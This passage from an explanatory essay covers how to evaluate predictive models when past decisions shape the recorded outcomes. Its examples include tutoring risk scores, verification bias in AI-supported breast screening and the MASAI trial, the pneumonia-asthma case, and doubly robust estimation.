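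Gower-Winter and Krempl also tried the test on the Open Bandit Dataset, from the fashion website ZOZOTOWN. For some visitors, the site chose at random whether a recommended item appeared on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. The researchers treated left and right as the two "predictions" and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but had no detectable effect in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was tiny, and clicks were rare. In repeated samples from the men's data, the test found the effect in only 9% of samples of 10,000 and 52% of samples of 100,000.

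The case study usefully shows how much data it can take to detect a small effect, but an item's position is closer to a decision than a prediction. The site had already acted by placing the item, so the study tests only the second link, from decision to outcome. Gower-Winter and Krempl also use the women's data to measure false alarms, which assumes that position had no effect there, but their own analysis implies that the test could have missed a very small effect.

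A significant result is evidence of dependence, but a non-significant result can occur even when the outcome depends on the decision. The sample may be too small, or the test may average over people whom the decision affects in opposite ways, so that the gains and losses cancel out. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their test can miss effects that vary with people's features. Comparing the groups separately for students with good and poor attendance, for example, would reveal some of these effects, but each comparison would have a smaller sample.

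Some researchers suggest that where effects are subtle and testing is too costly or unethical, it may be inappropriate to deploy machine learning at all unless another method can detect the effects. That seems too strict when a small effect would not change the decision. A confidence interval for the effect is more useful here than a verdict of "detected" or "not detected", because the decision-maker can check whether any effect inside the interval would change what she should do.

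### What past records can show

Many organisations can't randomise but have years of records. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study when the effect of a prediction can be estimated from such records. Their first result is that if the model is deterministic, an analyst cannot separate the effect of the score from the effect of the features behind it. Most models are deterministic, so two students with the same features always get the same score, and the records contain no such pair with different scores to compare.

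For example, suppose each missed class adds 2 to a student's risk score, and the records show that students lose 3 exam points for each class they miss. Absence alone may account for all 3 points. Or each absence may directly lower the exam result by 1 point, and each unit of the risk score may lower it by another point, perhaps because high scores discourage students. Both explanations fit the records equally well, but they predict different exam results if the school changes its risk scores. More data from the same model cannot show which explanation is correct.

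Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give three conditions under which the effect becomes identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine it:

- The predictions contain some randomness. For example, a system may add noise to its scores to protect privacy, so that similar students get different scores. The records then support conclusions about any score that the old system had some chance of giving to such a student.
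- The model is more complex than the direct relationship between features and outcome. Suppose the risk score rises with the square of the number of absences, while each absence directly costs the same number of exam points. Any curve in the link between absences and exam results must then come from the score.
- The predictions come in a few categories, such as "at risk" and "not at risk". A student's underlying risk changes smoothly with her features, but the category changes suddenly at a threshold, so a jump in outcomes at that threshold points to an effect of the prediction.

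The second condition is the most fragile. If the tenth absence does more harm than the first, an analyst who assumes otherwise will wrongly attribute the curve to the score. Under the third condition, an analyst can estimate the effect on people far from the threshold only by also assuming that the prediction has the same effect on everyone.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested their results on census data to which they had added simulated effects. They trained a second model to predict outcomes from both the features and the first model's prediction, then checked how well it predicted outcomes when a different first model was in use. Including the prediction reduced errors when any one of the three conditions held and increased them when none did. The experiment confirms the mathematics, but since the researchers built the conditions into the data, it can't show how often real records satisfy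 them.

### Thresholds and caseworkers

The third condition is the basis of a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose a school gives a tutor to every student whose predicted risk of failing is at least 60%. Students at 59% and 61% are very similar, but only those at 61% get tutors. If 48% of students just below the threshold fail and 40% of those just above it do, tutoring has reduced the failure rate by about 8 percentage points for students near the threshold. When staff follow the rule only some of the time, the analyst divides the change in the failure rate at the threshold by the change in the tutoring rate, as in the trial with warnings.

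The comparison is misleading if anything else changes at 60%, such as whether parents get a letter, or if teachers can push a favourite student's score over the threshold. It is also weak evidence about a student at 90%, who may be too far behind for a tutor to help. The observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system used this design.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that randomness in the decision can replace randomness in the prediction, provided that the prediction affects the outcome only through the decision. Such randomness can arise by accident when an office gives each new case to whichever caseworker is free. Suppose one caseworker enrols 60% of jobseekers in a training programme and another enrols 30%. A year later, 44% of the first caseworker's clients and 50% of the second's are unemployed. If clients were assigned to caseworkers purely by chance, the 6-point difference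 in unemployment is due to the caseworkers. Dividing it by the 30-point difference in enrolment suggests that training reduced unemployment by 20 percentage points among jobseekers whose enrolment depended on which caseworker they got.

That last step assumes that the caseworkers differ in no other way that matters. A caseworker who enrols more people may also give better advice, and the calculation would then attribute the benefit of that advice to the programme. The step also assumes that the more generous caseworker would enrol everyone the stricter one would. An analyst can check whether the two caseworkers' clients had similar ages and work histories, but cannot directly check either assumption. Since the design needs no predictions, an agency can use it to test the second link before buying a model.

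### People who see their own scores

All these methods can mislead if a prediction affects the outcome other than through the decision-maker's choice. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes an old distinction in economics between private predictions, which cannot affect events, and public ones, which can. A student's score becomes public in this sense once she reads it, because it can then affect what she does.

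In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) isolated this path in an online experiment with 566 people. Each played a borrower in a game with an investor, who could either keep 10 units of money or hand them over. If the investor handed them over, they tripled to 30, and the borrower could return as much as she liked. A machine learning model used survey answers to predict whether each borrower would return more than 10 units.

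Bauer and Gill asked every borrower what she would return under each prediction, before she knew which one was hers. Comparing borrowers who had received good and bad predictions would have repeated the mistake of comparing high-scored and low-scored people. They told one group that the investor had not seen the prediction, so any effect in that group came from borrowers seeing the prediction, not from being treated differently because of it. On average, these borrowers returned 13.2 units under a favourable prediction and 10.5 under an unfavourable one, compared with 12.2 among borrowers who received no prediction.

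A further group learned that the investor had seen the prediction, and returned only 9.1 units when it was unfavourable. Bauer and Gill suggest that these borrowers thought the investor expected little of them, having gone ahead despite the prediction. The shifts occurred mainly when the prediction contradicted the borrower's usual tendency, as measured by a survey question. So the model became more accurate partly because borrowers it would otherwise have predicted wrongly shifted their behaviour towards its predictions.

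The evidence for the path that bypasses the investor is suggestive but not strong. In that group, neither shift from the no-prediction average was significant at the usual 5% level once Bauer and Gill controlled for personal characteristics. Asking people to respond to both predictions in turn may also prompt them to give two different answers. The game lasted about ten minutes and players earned around three dollars, so it is unclear how long such an effect would last or whether it would occur when a job or a degree is at stake.

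*Keeping an Eye on Students* reports mixed results from a German university that emailed warnings to students with a high predicted risk of dropping out. The average effect was not significant. Some previously active students signed up for fewer exams and got slightly better grades. Inactive students did not respond, and dropout rose slightly in some degree programmes.

To separate the two paths, a school could randomly divide its students into four groups and show the score to nobody, to the counsellor only, to the student only, or to both. The student-only group would show whether reading the score changes anything by itself.

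### Ethics, cost and records

Assigning predictions by coin toss means deliberately giving people false information. A counsellor would hear that a thriving student was about to fail. In palliative care, one of Gower-Winter and Krempl's examples, a doctor might stop trying to cure a patient because of a randomly assigned prediction. In lending, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues observe that random predictions would mean random interest rates, which they say regulation currently prevents.

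Milder tests don't require false predictions. A school with 100 tutoring places and 200 eligible students has to turn half of them away anyway, so it could assign places by lottery to test the second link. It could limit the lottery to students near the threshold, where it has the least reason to prefer one student to another. To test the whole chain, the school could randomise whether a counsellor sees the true score, as Dane County did with its judge. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes hold-out sets, in which an organisation keeps part of the population outside the model's influence. The people held out may miss help that works, so the organisation should decide in advance how large the group will be and when to stop.

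A long test may also be out of date by the time it ends. A test of tutoring can finish within a school year, but a test of graduation may take four years, and by then the school may have changed its model and its tutors.

A school that never randomises can still make later analysis possible by keeping good records. For each student, it should store the prediction exactly as staff saw it, the model version and threshold in use, who saw the prediction and when, and what decision followed. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that public datasets rarely include the predictions in use when the data were collected. If a school overwrites last term's scores, it can no longer compare students on either side of last term's threshold.

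The school should also store the scores it hides from staff, a practice Wang and Baiocchi call silent deployment. It can then compare high-risk students whose counsellors saw the score with equally high-risk students whose counsellors did not.

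## What can still go wrong when the decision cannot change the outcome?

When an outcome is decision-independent, a developer can work out what the model should predict without assigning decisions at random. In breast screening, for example, a radiologist reads a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. These may include a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue for a laboratory to examine. The radiologist's decision does not affect whether the woman has a tumour on the day of the scan.

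A tumour detector is much easier to test than a model of course failure, because nobody has to estimate what would have happened under a different decision. The developer trains the detector on some past scans and counts its mistakes on others. If the labels are right and the test scans resemble future ones, the share of test scans it gets wrong is an estimate of how often it will be wrong in use.

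Information that only the human has also plays a different role when the decision cannot change the outcome. Suppose a counsellor knows that a student's father is ill and gives her a tutor for that reason. An analyst who sees only her grades will underestimate her risk and therefore the tutor's benefit, a problem called confounding. A radiologist may know that a woman has felt a lump, but knowing this cannot change whether she has a tumour. Guerdan and colleagues point out that the human may then be able to use such knowledge to improve on the model.

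In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial AI system on 249,402 past screenings from southern Denmark. The system did not use clinical data or earlier mammograms. In 23% of the cancer cases, either the system or the first radiologist detected a cancer that the other missed, so there seems to be room to improve detection.

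### Only some women get a biopsy

Breast screening produces selective labels because recalled women may get a biopsy, while most of the others get no further checks. In the causal diagram, the decision D has an arrow to the label Y but none to the tumour itself, Y*. Guerdan and colleagues, however, treat these two arrows as either both present or both absent.

Verification bias is the error in a test's measured accuracy that arises when the test result influences who gets the definitive check. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with a hypothetical clinic that scans 500 patients for cancer:

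| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with cancer whom the scan flags, and specificity is the share of people without cancer whom it clears. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan flagged 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy. If cancer is equally common among the rest, the normal group contains 50 cancers rather than the 5 found by biopsy. Scaling up the abnormal group in the same way gives 67 cancers. The scan therefore flagged 67 of about 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%. With the same correction, specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

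The correction relies heavily on a few patients. If the clinic had found one cancer among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans, corrected sensitivity would be 87%. If it had found none, corrected sensitivity would be 100%. The correction also assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If those 40 patients instead had biopsies because a doctor felt a lump, and none of the other 360 had cancer, the true sensitivity would be about 93%. The doctor's extra knowledge can therefore distort the results even when the outcome is decision-independent, because it affects which patients' cancers are recorded.

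The problem is common in research on AI. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of studies of thyroid nodules, found that verification bias was the most frequent type of bias, because laboratories generally confirm the diagnosis only for nodules that surgeons remove. *Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation* tested a chatbot on 100 mammography examinations from a screened group of 1,225 women. All 100 examinations had led to a biopsy, so the test can show how well the chatbot sorts suspicious cases, but not how many cancers it would find among women whom doctors had cleared.

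### Waiting for missed cancers to appear

Giving every woman a biopsy would supply the missing labels, but it would put many healthy women through a needless procedure. Researchers instead wait to see which women are later diagnosed. Some missed tumours grow until they cause symptoms, and doctors diagnose these "interval cancers" before the next scheduled scan. Others are found at the next screening.

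Adding these later diagnoses can reverse a comparison between humans and AI. Kühl and colleagues calculated sensitivity using three sets of cancers:

| Cancers counted | First radiologist | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Detected at screening | 84.9% | 79.1% |
| Those plus interval cancers | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Those plus cancers found at the next screening or up to seven years later | 31.5% | 35.9% |

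The middle row is equal because the researchers set the AI system's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity on those cancers. The top row favours the radiologists because a cancer counts as detected at screening only if radiologists recalled the woman, so the row omits tumours that only the AI system flagged.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on past mammograms of 115,973 British women. It flagged 91% of the 876 cancers that screening had detected, but only about a quarter of the 336 interval cancers and about a quarter of the 789 found at the next screening. Its sensitivity for all 2,001 cancers was 54%, compared with 44% for the first human reader. A developer could truthfully advertise the system as 91% or 54% sensitive, depending on which cancers were counted.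 Six of the studies that Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024) reviewed in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* measured sensitivity and specificity, and two of those six counted only cancers detected at screening.

It is hard to say how long follow-up should last. Using Swedish data, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) found in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* that radiologists' measured sensitivity fell from 93% with one year of follow-up to 73% with two, 54% with three and 33% with four. They regard three years as the shortest period that avoids favouring radiologists over AI.

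A longer follow-up also includes tumours that were invisible or absent on the day of the scan. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) asked radiologists to re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. For 82 of the women, the radiologists saw no abnormality. "Cancer diagnosed within three years" is therefore a different outcome from "tumour present today", and the diagnosis can depend on the radiologist's decision.

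### The Swedish trial

When researchers run an AI system on old scans, nobody can follow up the women whom only the system flagged. MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, avoided this problem by using AI in live screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reported the trial's main results.

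Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each scan. With AI, the system gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). Two radiologists then read each scan in roughly the riskiest tenth, and one radiologist read each of the others. Radiologists had instructions to recall women with scores in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read. AI support cut the number of readings by 44%.

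| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%. The result met that standard, but it does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

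The sensitivities were calculated only from the cancers that doctors knew about, 420 with AI and 355 without. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours on the day of the scan, and chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in fifty. Most likely, the group without AI had more undiagnosed tumours. Leaving them out makes reading without AI look more sensitive than it was. If both groups had tumours at the rate diagnosed in the AI group, sensitivity without AI was about 63%, not 74%.

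The missing labels matter most for in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Screening detected 68 of these with AI and 45 without, and only 7 and 4 more, respectively, appeared as interval cancers. Measured sensitivity was therefore 91% with AI and 92% without, even though AI-supported reading found about 50% more in situ cancers. Missed in situ cancers probably seldom cause symptoms within two years, so follow-up finds few of them.

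### Cancers that would never have caused harm

Some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would otherwise never have been diagnosed in the woman's lifetime. The tumour is real, so finding it raises a detector's score, but the woman may have surgery she does not need. If a radiologist misses such a tumour, follow-up never reveals the mistake, and the reading counts as a correct all-clear.

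Hernström and colleagues argue that AI support mostly found cancers that matter. The additional invasive cancers were mainly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and detection of the lowest-grade in situ cancers did not increase. In its position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel also interprets these results as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is plausible, but size and grade are only indirect evidence of how a tumour would have developed without treatment.

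Comparing total diagnoses over many years would give more direct evidence. If AI support only finds cancers earlier, the group without it should eventually have as many diagnoses. *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis Using Long-Term Follow-Up* takes this approach, using excess diagnoses over 15 years after a single round of screening. The Swedish comparison would be harder to interpret because women in both groups can keep going to screening, and a later scan may find the same harmless tumours.

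### Errors in the labels

A label can also be wrong, or measure something other than what people care about. A biopsy needle may miss the tumour, and annotators may mistake an old plantation for natural forest in a satellite image. Ratings of toxic comments vary with who the annotators are, what context they see and how the instructions define toxicity.

Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that label errors can make a test look better or worse, depending on whether the test and the labels tend to be wrong about the same patients. Suppose 90% of a set of yes-or-no labels are right. A model that is right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to those in the labels, will agree with 86% of the labels, because both are right in 85.5% of cases and both are wrong in 0.5%. A model that has learned to copy the labels' mistakes will agree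 with every label and so score higher, even though it is right only 90% of the time.

More test data with the same faults won't reveal them. Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which a developer imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what concerns remain. A perfect predictor of "cancer confirmed within two years" would miss slow-growing tumours and flag overdiagnosed ones. A perfect predictor of annotators' ratings would miss an insult the annotators didn't recognise.

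They also suggest checking a model against other labels that should be related to the thing of interest. For example, a developer who trained a detector on cancers found at screening could see how many interval cancers it flags.

### Annotators who see the model's answer

Pavlou and colleagues describe diagnostic review bias, in which a positive result on the test under study leads people to search harder for disease during the definitive check. Something similar can happen when annotators see a model's suggestion before they choose a label.

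Suppose annotators working alone would agree with a model on 800 of 1,000 comments. If they see its suggestions first and defer to it on half of the other 200, they will agree with it on 900. The model's accuracy, measured against their labels, rises from 80% to 90% even though the model hasn't changed.

Some of the evidence that people defer to AI in this way comes from clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that clinicians' accuracy fell sharply when AI suggestions were wrong, though the studies were small or not randomised. Annotators may behave differently, since they often have more time and less at stake. The Swedish trial partly guarded against deference by hiding the AI system's marks until a radiologist had finished reading the scan, but the radiologist could see the risk score from the start. The trial's cancer labels came from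 pathology reports, which are less likely than opinions about an image to be influenced by an AI suggestion.

A developer can measure how much a model's suggestions influence annotators by having two groups label the same random sample and showing the suggestions to only one group. If that group agrees with the model more often, its labels will overstate the model's accuracy.

### New scans and old thresholds

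Even a model with perfect labels can do badly on new cases that differ from its training cases. Kelly and colleagues used scans from 2016 to set a threshold for the Google system, then ran the system on new scans at 12 London sites in 2023 without letting it affect care. At the two screening services, the system would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. It still ranked suspicious scans above normal ones about as well as before, but the old threshold flagged too many women. After about two weeks, the researchers chose a stricter threshold, and its recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

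Changing equipment can have a similar effect. Schurz and colleagues chose thresholds for three AI systems using one manufacturer's images and applied them to another's. Moving from Philips to GE images reduced cancer detection by 13% to 33%. Moving from GE to Philips raised detection by 11% to 33% but also raised the false-positive rate by 63% to 442%.

A hospital can monitor its recall rate from the first week, but it needs much longer to learn whether the system has begun to miss more cancers, because it has to wait for the missed cancers to appear.

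### Whether a recall does any good

We can't tell from a prediction's accuracy whether acting on it is worthwhile. In the Swedish trial, screening with AI support detected 76 more cancers and caused 7 more false alarms. The value of the extra detections depends on what happens to those 76 women. Earlier treatment may save some of their lives. Others would have done just as well with a later diagnosis, or will die of the cancer anyway, and treatment can only harm any woman whose tumour was overdiagnosed.

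A correct prediction may not lead to a recall. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes a study in which human readers settled disagreements between a radiologist and an AI system. They correctly overruled many of the system's false alarms, but they also overruled it for some women who later turned out to have cancer.

For the same scan, death from breast cancer is a decision-dependent outcome, because a radiologist's decision to recall a woman can lead to earlier treatment that prevents her death. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that screening programmes help to reduce deaths from the disease. Even a perfectly accurate test would not prevent deaths from a cancer that no treatment could affect. Detecting the tumour is an umbrella problem, but deciding whether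 screening is worth doing is closer to a rain-dance problem, because most of screening's value comes from changing what happens to the patient.

The Swedish trial has not settled whether AI support saves lives. Sánchez points out that none of its three published analyses measured deaths from breast cancer.

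## What does a model learn from outcomes that past decisions shaped, and what should it predict instead?

When a decision can change the outcome, past outcomes partly reflect past decisions. A recorded-outcome model ignores those decisions, so it estimates a mixture of potential outcomes. Let e(X) be the share of people with features X who got help in the past. If chance alone determined which of them got it, then:

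E[Y|X] = e(X) × E[Y(1)|X] + (1 − e(X)) × E[Y(0)|X]

The weights in this average come from past practice, which may have little to do with the choice the decision-maker faces now. Rearranging the formula gives:

recorded risk = baseline risk − (share helped × reduction in risk from help)

The model therefore underestimates baseline risk most for people whom the organisation helped often and effectively.

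### Three groups of students

Consider a school with three groups of 100 students, whose chances of failing maths depend on whether they have a tutor:

| Group | Failure without a tutor | Failure with a tutor | Tutored in the past | Recorded failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 75% | 30% |
| B | 40% | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| C | 80% | 75% | 0% | 80% |

In group A, 15 of the 75 tutored students and 15 of the 25 untutored students failed, so the records show 30 failures among 100 students. Nobody in B or C had a tutor, so their recorded failure rates equal their baseline risks. A model trained on these records predicts the lowest failure risk for group A, although tutoring helps its students most and, without it, they are more likely to fail than students in B.

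The school now has 100 or 200 tutoring places and fills them from the top of a ranking:

| Ranking by | Order | Failures prevented with 100 places | Failures prevented with 200 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded failure | C, B, A | 5 | 15 |
| Baseline risk | C, A, B | 5 | 45 |
| Treatment effect | A, B, C | 40 | 50 |

Before the school had a model, it used 75 places and prevented 30 failures, leaving 150. If it adds 25 places and follows the recorded-outcome model, every place goes to group C and failures rise to 175. Even with 200 places, following the model would leave 165 failures. Assigning 100 places by lottery would prevent about 18 failures, compared with 5 under the model.

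Ranking by baseline risk makes no difference with 100 places, because group C still comes first. With 200 places, it does nearly as well as ranking by treatment effect, because group A moves ahead of group B. The rankings differ widely in this invented example, but only field experiments can show how much they differ among real students.

### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known real case comes from a 1990s project in Pittsburgh that aimed to find pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods for predicting which patients would die. It used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, and about 11% of these patients died. All of them were in hospital, so the records had no outcomes for patients who stayed at home.

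Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, used the same records to learn if-then rules. Doctors on the project wanted about 99% of the patients labelled "low risk" to survive. One set of rules met that standard. It labelled 1,521 of 4,352 test patients as low risk, and 15 of them died. But all 1,521 had received hospital care. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged that using the rules to send patients home would assume that low-risk patients were no more likely to die at home than in hospital. They planned to check this with data that included outpatients. Cooper and colleagues also called for validation, preferably in randomised trials.

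*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a rule-learning system which found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below average. A hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have withheld the intensive care that made the risk low.

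In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. At home, they would lose any advantage from intensive care but might keep part of any advantage from early treatment. The hospital records can't show how much they would keep, since no patient in them stayed at home.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the team judged them too risky to use on patients because, although it could correct the asthma problem, it didn't know what other dangerous patterns the networks might have learned. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it. Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new, easily inspected model on the same patients' data. It again associated asthma with lower risk, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain.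 They suspected that patients with lung disease or past chest pain had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

Editing a model by hand has limits. If a developer deletes the asthma feature, the model gives an asthmatic patient the same risk as an otherwise similar patient, which is still too low if asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Giving asthma a positive weight is more sensible, but a doctor then has to judge how large the weight should be. Someone also has to notice the problem. If intensive care had lowered asthmatic patients' death rate only to the average, the model would have shown no effect of asthma, and perhaps nobody would have suspected a problem.

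In slides from another talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model a good one for health insurers, though it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they usually get, and the mixture is the right quantity for that.

### Selective labels, selection bias and confounding

The mixture formula assumes that chance determined who got help among people with the same features. Real records are usually messier.

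Selective labels leave gaps in the training data. The school has Y(0) only for untutored students, and a lender has no repayment records for applicants it refused. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example of how badly a model can go wrong when it learns only from accepted cases. In lending terms, 90% of applicants are of one type and 10% of another, and all of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number. Raising that number increases the predicted chance of repayment for the rarer type and reduces the predicted chance for the common type by the same amount.

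The lender accepts only the rarer type and sees them all repay. Training on these records pushes the number as high as it can go, and the model then predicts with high confidence that the common type will default. If the lender had records for everyone, training would have set the number to zero and given both types the same prediction. The example relies on a very crude model. A more flexible one could fit the accepted applicants without changing its prediction for the others, but it would have no evidence about them.

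Selection bias arises because past decisions depended on people's features, so the people with a given kind of record don't represent everyone. Group A makes up a third of the school but only 25 of the 225 students who had no tutor, so a model of failure without tutoring has little data on that group. Of those 25 students, 15 failed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 79% for the failure rate. If the model is too simple to fit all three groups, it will mostly fit B and C. Developers sometimes compensate by giving the rarer cases more weight in training.

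Confounding is harder to fix because its cause is not in the data. Suppose that the records don't distinguish group A from group C, but counsellors could tell them apart by talking to the students and gave tutors only to students in A. Of the 75 tutored students, 20% failed, compared with 76% of the 125 untutored ones. Tutoring seems to lower the failure rate by 56 percentage points, but its true average effect across these 200 students is 22.5 points. Most of the untutored students were in group C and would probably have failed even with a tutor. The estimate of baseline risk is also wrong, at 76% instead of 70%. More records of the same kind would make both estimates more precise without removing the bias.

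Sometimes the missing feature is available to developers but not to the people who use the model. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of race and gender, which the law may bar a deployed model from using. A developer can use such features to estimate the potential outcomes, then train a second model to predict those estimates from the permitted features alone.

### Three possible targets

A developer who wants to avoid the mixture can aim for one of three quantities:

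- **Baseline risk**, E[Y(0)|X], suits an organisation whose task is to find the people in most danger. In the example it is 60%, 40% and 80% for groups A, B and C.
- **The outcome under each option**, E[Y(d)|X] for every available d, shows what would happen with and without help. For group A it is 60% without a tutor and 20% with one.
- **The treatment effect**, E[Y(1) − Y(0)|X], shows how much difference help makes. Tutoring lowers failure by 40, 10 and 5 points in the three groups.

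Predicting the outcome under each option is the most demanding choice, but the other two quantities can be calculated from those predictions. A school that only wants to prevent as many failures as possible can rely on the treatment effect alone. If it also cares which students are worst off, it needs more than that, because a student whose risk falls from 90% to 80% has the same treatment effect as one whose risk falls from 15% to 5%.

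Baseline risk is usually the easiest to estimate. The simplest method is to train an ordinary model on the untreated cases only. For the school, that means leaving the 75 tutored students out of the training data but still scoring everyone.

*Bridging the gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2024) discusses another alternative, policy learning, in which the developer trains a system to recommend who should get help. The system does not need accurate predictions for each person, but somebody has to decide in advance what the help should achieve.

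### What the records have to satisfy

Estimating potential outcomes from past records requires assuming consistency, no interference, overlap, and no unmeasured confounding. The first two are usually built into the notation. Some of these assumptions hold in the tutoring example only because the example is invented.

| Assumption | What it requires | In the tutoring example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Y = Y(D), so "a tutor" must mean much the same thing for everyone | Holds if all the tutoring was alike |
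| No interference | One student's tutor does not affect another student's result | Holds here, but could fail in a real classroom |
| Overlap | People with the same features had some chance of each decision being studied | Fails for tutoring in groups B and C |
| No unmeasured confounding | Among people with the same features, who got help was unrelated to how they would have done | Holds if the school chose at random within group A |

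Estimating baseline risk requires only part of the overlap assumption, that everyone had some chance of going without help. All three groups meet that condition. But estimating a treatment effect also requires that some people in each group received help. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues point out that if only some subgroups received an intervention in the past, it is difficult to assess its effect on the others.

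The school's records are therefore compatible with any failure rate from 0% to 100% for tutored students in groups B and C. Tutoring 100 students in group C could prevent as many as 80 failures or cause as many as 20. Even if the school assumes that tutoring never does harm, the number prevented could be from 0 to 80, so the records don't show whether tutoring helps group A or group C more.

A model will still produce a prediction for group C, but it depends on how the model extrapolates from group A, where tutoring cut failures by two-thirds, or 40 percentage points. If the model applies the same proportion to group C, it predicts a fall from 80% to 27% and puts C at the top of the ranking. If it subtracts the same 40 points, A and C tie. Both versions fit the records perfectly, but both greatly overestimate the benefit for group C, where tutoring helps only 5 students in 100.

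The pneumonia records had a more dangerous version of the same defect, because they included nobody who stayed at home. The school could fill the gap by offering some places in B and C by lottery. But Caruana and colleagues observe that randomising patients' care is usually unethical, and few hospitals would send asthmatic patients with pneumonia home to collect data on their outcomes.

### Doubly robust estimation

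Where the four assumptions hold, there are two obvious ways to estimate failure without tutoring. One is to predict it for everyone from the untutored students' results. The other is to count the untutored students' failures but give more weight to students of a kind that usually got tutors. Doubly robust estimation combines the two approaches:

1. Using the untutored students, build a model m(X) that predicts failure without a tutor.
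2. Using all the students, build a model e(X) that predicts the chance of getting a tutor.
3. Start with the prediction m(X) for every student, tutored or not.
4. For each untutored student, find the error in the prediction, Y − m(X), and divide it by 1 − e(X), the chance of having no tutor. Add the result to that student's prediction.
5. Average over the students of interest.

In symbols, with D = 1 for a tutored student, each student contributes:

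m(X) + [(1 − D) / (1 − e(X))] × (Y − m(X))

Suppose the first model wrongly predicts that 40% of group A would fail without tutors. That rate implies 10 failures among the 25 untutored students, but 15 failed. Each untutored student represents four students in the group, because only a quarter had no tutor, so the 5 extra failures count as 20. Adding 20 to the predicted 40 gives the correct answer, 60 failures in 100 students.

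Now suppose the first model is right, but the second wrongly puts the chance of getting a tutor at 50%. The first model predicts 15 failures among the untutored students and 15 occur, so the wrong weights have no error to multiply and the estimate is again 60%. The method is called doubly robust because only one of the two models has to be right. If both are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 50%.

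The result describes a group, because the individual values make sense only as part of an average. With the first model's wrong prediction of 40%, an untutored student in group A who failed would contribute a value of 280%, and one who passed would contribute −120%. The method also becomes unstable when nearly everyone of a certain kind got help, because the few who didn't then represent a great many others.

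It also doesn't remove confounding. If the school can't tell A from C, both of its models may fit the records perfectly, but the estimated baseline risk will still be 76% instead of 70%.

### How much confounding would change the answer?

The records alone cannot establish whether confounding is absent, but sensitivity analysis can show how strong confounding would have to be to overturn a conclusion.

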